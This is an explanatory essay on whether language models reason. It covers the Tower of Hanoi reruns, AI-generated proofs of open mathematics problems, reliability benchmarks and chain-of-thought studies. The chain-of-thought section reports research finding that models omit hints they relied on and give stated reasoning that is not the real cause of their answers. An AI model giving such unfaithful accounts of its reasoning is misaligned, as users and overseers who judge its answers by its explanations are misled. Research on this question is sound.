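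Sinha and colleagues found that error rates rose over the course of a task they designed. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task requires no planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But when the models answered without any thinking, even the best of the seven Qwen and Gemma models was wrong more often than not within 15 turns. The team then planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, and the more they planted, the more new mistakes the models made. One would expect roughly this from training on next-token prediction, because a text full of errors probably continues with more of them.

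Sinha and colleagues argue that the models Apple tested had the correct plan, since they followed it for many moves, and failed only in carrying it out. Their own data complicate this a little, because the planted mistakes didn't affect Qwen models with thinking switched on, and Apple's study became famous for the collapse of thinking models. But those Qwen models didn't use their earlier answers, whereas a model writing one long list of moves has to build on its earlier moves.

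Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. When the team gave all the words at once and required the right total at least 80% of the time, the large models answering directly couldn't get past six words. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. The task is addition, which a model can do in any order, so these results are weak evidence of how far the same models would get with Tower of Hanoi.

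### One move at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also reran Tower of Hanoi in small pieces, to see whether a model does better when it doesn't have to write everything at once. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves, then started a new request from the position it had reached. They tried three to ten disks, ten times each. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of the answer can't have been the whole problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse and began to struggle at four disks. The copies often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

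Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got the opposite result. They solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that is not a reasoning model. In each request, they gave the model a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program passed the new position on to the next request.

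For every move, the team collected several answers and accepted the first one to lead all others by three votes. If the model is right with probability p and its wrong answers all agree with one another, which is the worst case, an answer with a lead of k votes is correct with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

Suppose the model makes one mistake in a thousand moves. Without voting, it has no realistic chance of completing a million moves correctly. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about one in a billion, and the run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. This works only if the mistakes are mostly independent. The team therefore discarded answers in the wrong format and answers longer than 750 tokens, because long answers were much more likely to be wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

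This probably succeeded where the Gemini rerun failed because of the strategy and the request for a single move, since Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had reused Apple's prompts for the rerun with minor changes. Voting doesn't explain the difference, because a model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would solve eight disks about three times out of four without it. The strategy alone isn't enough either, since Apple's models did no better with pseudocode when they had to write the whole solution in one answer.

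Meyerson and colleagues also measured how often various models, including o3-mini, which Apple had tested, got a single move wrong. The error rate stayed about the same as they added disks, so a move in a large puzzle is no harder than a move in a small one if a separate program keeps track of the position. That fits the view that the models Apple tested failed more because they lost their place than because they didn't know the method. The prompts included a strategy, but it was the one that models most often suggested when they weren't given any. Still, the models didn't have to remember anything themselves, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether any of this counts as reasoning.

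## Where the two sides part, and the evidence since

Rerunning Apple's puzzles explained much about why early 2025 models failed at them, but it couldn't show whether those models reason. The two sides still disagree about whether models can solve problems unlike their training data, whether reasoning has to be reliable, whether a written chain of thought shows how a model reached its answer, and what "reasoning" means. Most of the new evidence concerns unfamiliar problems, and nearly all of it dates from 2026.

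### Problems unlike the training data

The sceptics' cleanest evidence comes from a small network whose makers knew everything in its training data. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke describes how researchers at Arizona State University trained this network, which has about 600,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), to transform strings of letters. One instruction might mean "advance each letter by one", which turns A B C D into B C D E. The training examples chained several instructions together and included the intermediate strings. When a test combined two instructions that had each appeared in training but never together, the network often carried out a similar combination from its training data instead. It also did worse on chains slightly longer than those in its training data.

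Goedecke objects that the network is far too small to represent a commercial model, and that the task gives it no chance to notice a mistake and try another approach. He is probably right about the size. But the experiment shows what pattern matching looks like when all the training data is visible. Outsiders can't see all the training data for the leading commercial models, so the best substitute is to test them on a problem nobody has solved.

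When a model is said to have solved an open problem, someone still has to check that nobody had solved it before. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of those problems, pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in the published literature.

In early 2025, most models scored under 5% on new olympiad problems that human contestants could solve. But in May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, the key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, a very different part of mathematics. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote in a commentary requested by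 OpenAI that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to the standard of a top journal.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and the value of one determines the value of the other, as in "y is x plus 3". If some solution satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints from there. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that, roughly, when a few constraints have to fail, even a poor approximation can be extremely hard to find. For example, with enough possible values per variable, it is NP-hard to tell a game in which 99% of the constraints can be satisfied from one in which at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy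 to check.

Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, tried to separate the new from the old in 38 groups of OpenAI's results. AI systems did the first readings and the literature searches, so the verdicts on novelty are provisional. Much of the Unique Games proof is old, including its starting point and a central theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra. The new part is a way of encoding answers together with a kind of random noise. The noise rarely changes what an honest encoding decodes to, but it disrupts other strategies enough for the old theorem to apply to them. In 2018, Barak, Kothari and Steurer proposed getting the same effect with a more complicated test, but they could not make the parts work together. The AI proof keeps the simple test and changes the noise.

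The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband and fellow complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) quotes her as saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She found the paper almost unreadable, with irrelevant citations and no explanation of why the earlier work it mentioned applied. One would expect such a text from an author that had learned what papers look like. But the proof checker Lean accepts the argument, so it is sound.

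### Why recall cannot explain the invariant subspace proof

Recall is even easier to rule out for the invariant subspace problem, which an internal Claude model solved on 14 November 2026. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. The axis is an invariant subspace, a smaller part of the space that the operation maps into itself. Every linear operation on a finite-dimensional complex space of two or more dimensions has one. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the same is true of every linear operation that stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor in infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles work much as they do in ordinary geometry.

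Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operations without invariant subspaces in the 1980s, but only in Banach spaces, where vectors have lengths but the angles between them need not be defined. Most published claims to have solved the Hilbert-space problem held that an invariant subspace always exists. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced this result in 2013, then withdrew their paper after someone found a gap. Enflo made the same claim in 2023. So did Charles Neville, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). A model that repeated those claims would have given the wrong answer. Claude's five-page paper constructs an operation on Hilbert space whose only invariant subspaces are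 the zero vector alone and the whole space.

The model did have help. On 5 November it had read a construction from OpenAI's October release, which solved a related but easier problem. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains, that construction keeps its building blocks apart with projections that commute with the operation, meaning that the order in which one applies them makes no difference. It's a short step to see why copying this could not work. Call the operation T and the projection P, and take any vector x that P leaves in place. Then

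P(Tx) = T(Px) = Tx,

so P leaves Tx in place as well. The vectors that P leaves in place therefore form an invariant subspace, which is exactly what the new construction had to avoid. Claude's version instead links copies of the same block through small disturbances.

*Go Check Yourself* rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three proof checkers. It also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert space, not Banach spaces in general, so the model had not just restated Enflo's or Read's result.

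This refutes the claim that models can only repeat solutions they have seen. A weaker claim could still be true, that every step resembles something in the training data and only the combination is new. A good way to test that would be to train a large model only on texts from before some discovery and see whether it can make it.

### Whether reasoning has to be reliable

A proof shows that a model succeeded once, but sceptics reply that someone who has a rule should be able to apply it every time. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab got results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

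*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models answer questions that people find easy. The team gave 18 models 544 prompts, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right over repeated tries and across the variants. Weaker models dropped much further. Given several tries, each of the 12 models in the main comparison could solve at least 98.5% of the groups, but the least consistent one solved only 18.6% of them every time.

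Occasional independent errors would explain most of the drop from 97% to 86% among the best models. A model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time if its errors were independent (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885).

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model that miscounts the mugs may have misread the picture but reasoned correctly from that misreading. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, which fits this explanation. If the 73% also holds for the five best models, they fail for reasons other than perception on about one prompt in a hundred.

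Some failures, though, happen on every attempt. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests how well AI agents use satellite images to answer questions about changes in land. It includes 226 questions that each model tried three times. Claude Opus 5.5 got 193 right every time, 13 right once or twice, and 20 wrong every time. The 13 mixed results look like occasional slips, but the 20 repeated failures suggest that those questions require something the model can't do, at least with the tools it had. The much weaker GPT-6 Luna was inconsistent on 100 questions.

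The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), reports that OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts and patched 14 the day after releasing them in October, because of errors with plus and minus signs. That is about 2% of the release, and mathematicians make the same kind of mistake.

Perfect reliability therefore seems too strict a requirement for reasoning, since no person meets it. Goedecke similarly notes that people also do what the Arizona State paper's authors fault models for: relying on familiar templates, overthinking easy problems and giving up on hard ones. But the pattern of errors can still help distinguish occasional slips from reliance on a question's surface details. One could ask a model the same question many times, then change the names and numbers while keeping the rule the same. If it makes about as many errors either way, they are probably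 slips. If it does much worse on the altered versions, it was relying on surface details. The consistency score in *Humanity's First Exam* combines repeated tries with variants, so it can't distinguish between these two causes.

### What the chain of thought reveals

A model can give the right answer and still give a false account of how it got there. To test for this, researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint toward a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* used this method and found that models did not always mention the hints they used.

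Training models to reason seems to help somewhat. *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of the same problem, cites an experiment in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek's R1 were substantially more faithful than models without such training. But that experiment used only hints that tempt a model to agree with the user.

Planted hints are also rather artificial, and a model might leave them out of its chain because it treats them as part of the instructions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids this by using ordinary questions and looking for contradictions. Suppose a model answers yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for its answer. Reasoning models did better than others on this test too, but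 were still not entirely faithful.

Other researchers have altered the chain itself to see whether the answer changes. Quanta Magazine describes several of these experiments:

- In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought.
- In 2025, the laboratory of Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University replaced correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall.
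- Also in 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' chains had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

The most striking result is that even dots can help a model, because meaningless tokens still let it do more computation. The experiment shows that a chain of thought can help without meaning anything, but it doesn't show that the chains of commercial models are meaningless.

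The 30% to 60% figure is also easy to overinterpret, since it implies that 40% to 70% of the steps did affect the answer. A step with no effect can still be a real check, as when someone adds up a bill twice and gets the same total. Apple's team had already seen models continue long after finding the right answer.

Kambhampati draws a stronger conclusion. He told Quanta Magazine that the text works like mumbling to jog one's memory, and that its meaning hardly matters as long as it makes a good answer more likely. His view explains the replaced chains well, but it's harder to apply to the running totals that Sinha and colleagues asked for, which models could continue much further with thinking than without. Extra tokens of any kind might explain part of that gain, but the simplest explanation is that the models wrote down intermediate totals and used them.

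The faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning matters little for a mathematical proof, because the steps are the answer and Lean can check them however the model found them. Human mathematicians also leave failed attempts out of their published proofs. Faithfulness matters far more when a model gives medical advice or explains why it took some action, because the reader has little besides the explanation to judge by.

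Outsiders can't run these experiments properly on the strongest models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought behind the unit-distance proof and that anyone could look at it, but the released text was a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw chains private. Independent researchers would need to read the chains, alter them and rerun the models to learn whether the chains are faithful.

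### What counts as reasoning

The essay in Quanta Magazine describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from each other. One side in the dispute cares mostly about the conclusion, and the other cares mostly about the steps.

Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than to argue about why they can do it. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that the models work. She compares them to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is useful although nobody knows exactly which statistical associations it relies on. But she wants "the right answer for the right reason", because people need to know when they can trust a model. Her research found that reasoning models did well on visual puzzles by using superficial shortcuts. A shortcut that works on a test may fail on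 the next problem, so how a model reaches an answer matters most when nobody can check the answer.

The essay also revives a 1976 warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. He wrote that a programmer who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he ought to prove, and should instead call it "G0034" and see whether he can convince anyone that it understands. The same complaint applies to "reasoning model" and also to "stochastic parrot", which assumes the opposite. Aaronson (2026) used the latter label as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and had to add a note for readers who thought he meant it.

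Goedecke argues that anyone who calls a model's reasoning fake should either define real reasoning or compare the model's reasoning with how people reason. That seems right, and few of the critical studies do either. His own definition is more doubtful. He says that reasoning means choosing between several approaches, while following a set procedure is only computation. By that definition, a student who works carefully through a long division isn't reasoning, but a simple program that tries every route through a maze might be. Similarly, a model that loses its place in the Tower of Hanoi has failed at computation by his definition, but at reasoning if reasoning means applying a rule to new cases. The two sides can agree on every measurement and still reach opposite verdicts, so this part of the dispute is about what the word means.

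Applying a rule involves matching a pattern, though both sides tend to assume that a model either matches patterns or reasons. To use the rule "if A then B", a reasoner has to recognise that a case has that form. The small networks that Marcus trained on even numbers failed on odd ones because the pattern they learned was too narrow. "Copy every digit" is also a pattern, but it is general enough to work on both.

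One of OpenAI's October proofs shows how pattern matching and reasoning can work together. It settles a 1979 question about whether Thompson's group F, a collection of ways to stretch and squeeze a line segment in pieces, is amenable. Roughly, a group is amenable if one can take averages over the whole group that stay the same when the group acts on itself. According to Xie, the proof uses a 1983 theorem about a map that moves every point of an infinite-dimensional ball by at least a fixed distance. If F were amenable, averaging would produce a point that the map barely moves, which is impossible. Xie found no earlier use of the theorem for this problem. Recognizing that an old theorem might help with an apparently unrelated question is very sophisticated pattern matching. The model then had to devise a new construction to connect the two and show that every step held, which it did in five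 pages.

Kambhampati's account allows for some of this. He calls what the models do "approximate retrieval" and places it between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. He thinks newer models do better mostly because they have more examples and better training signals, and that they usually haven't learned the underlying algorithm. Bubeck says Apple's results came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. They could test this disagreement without settling what "reasoning" means by giving current models longer and longer versions of Apple's puzzles, with new rules, until the models fail.
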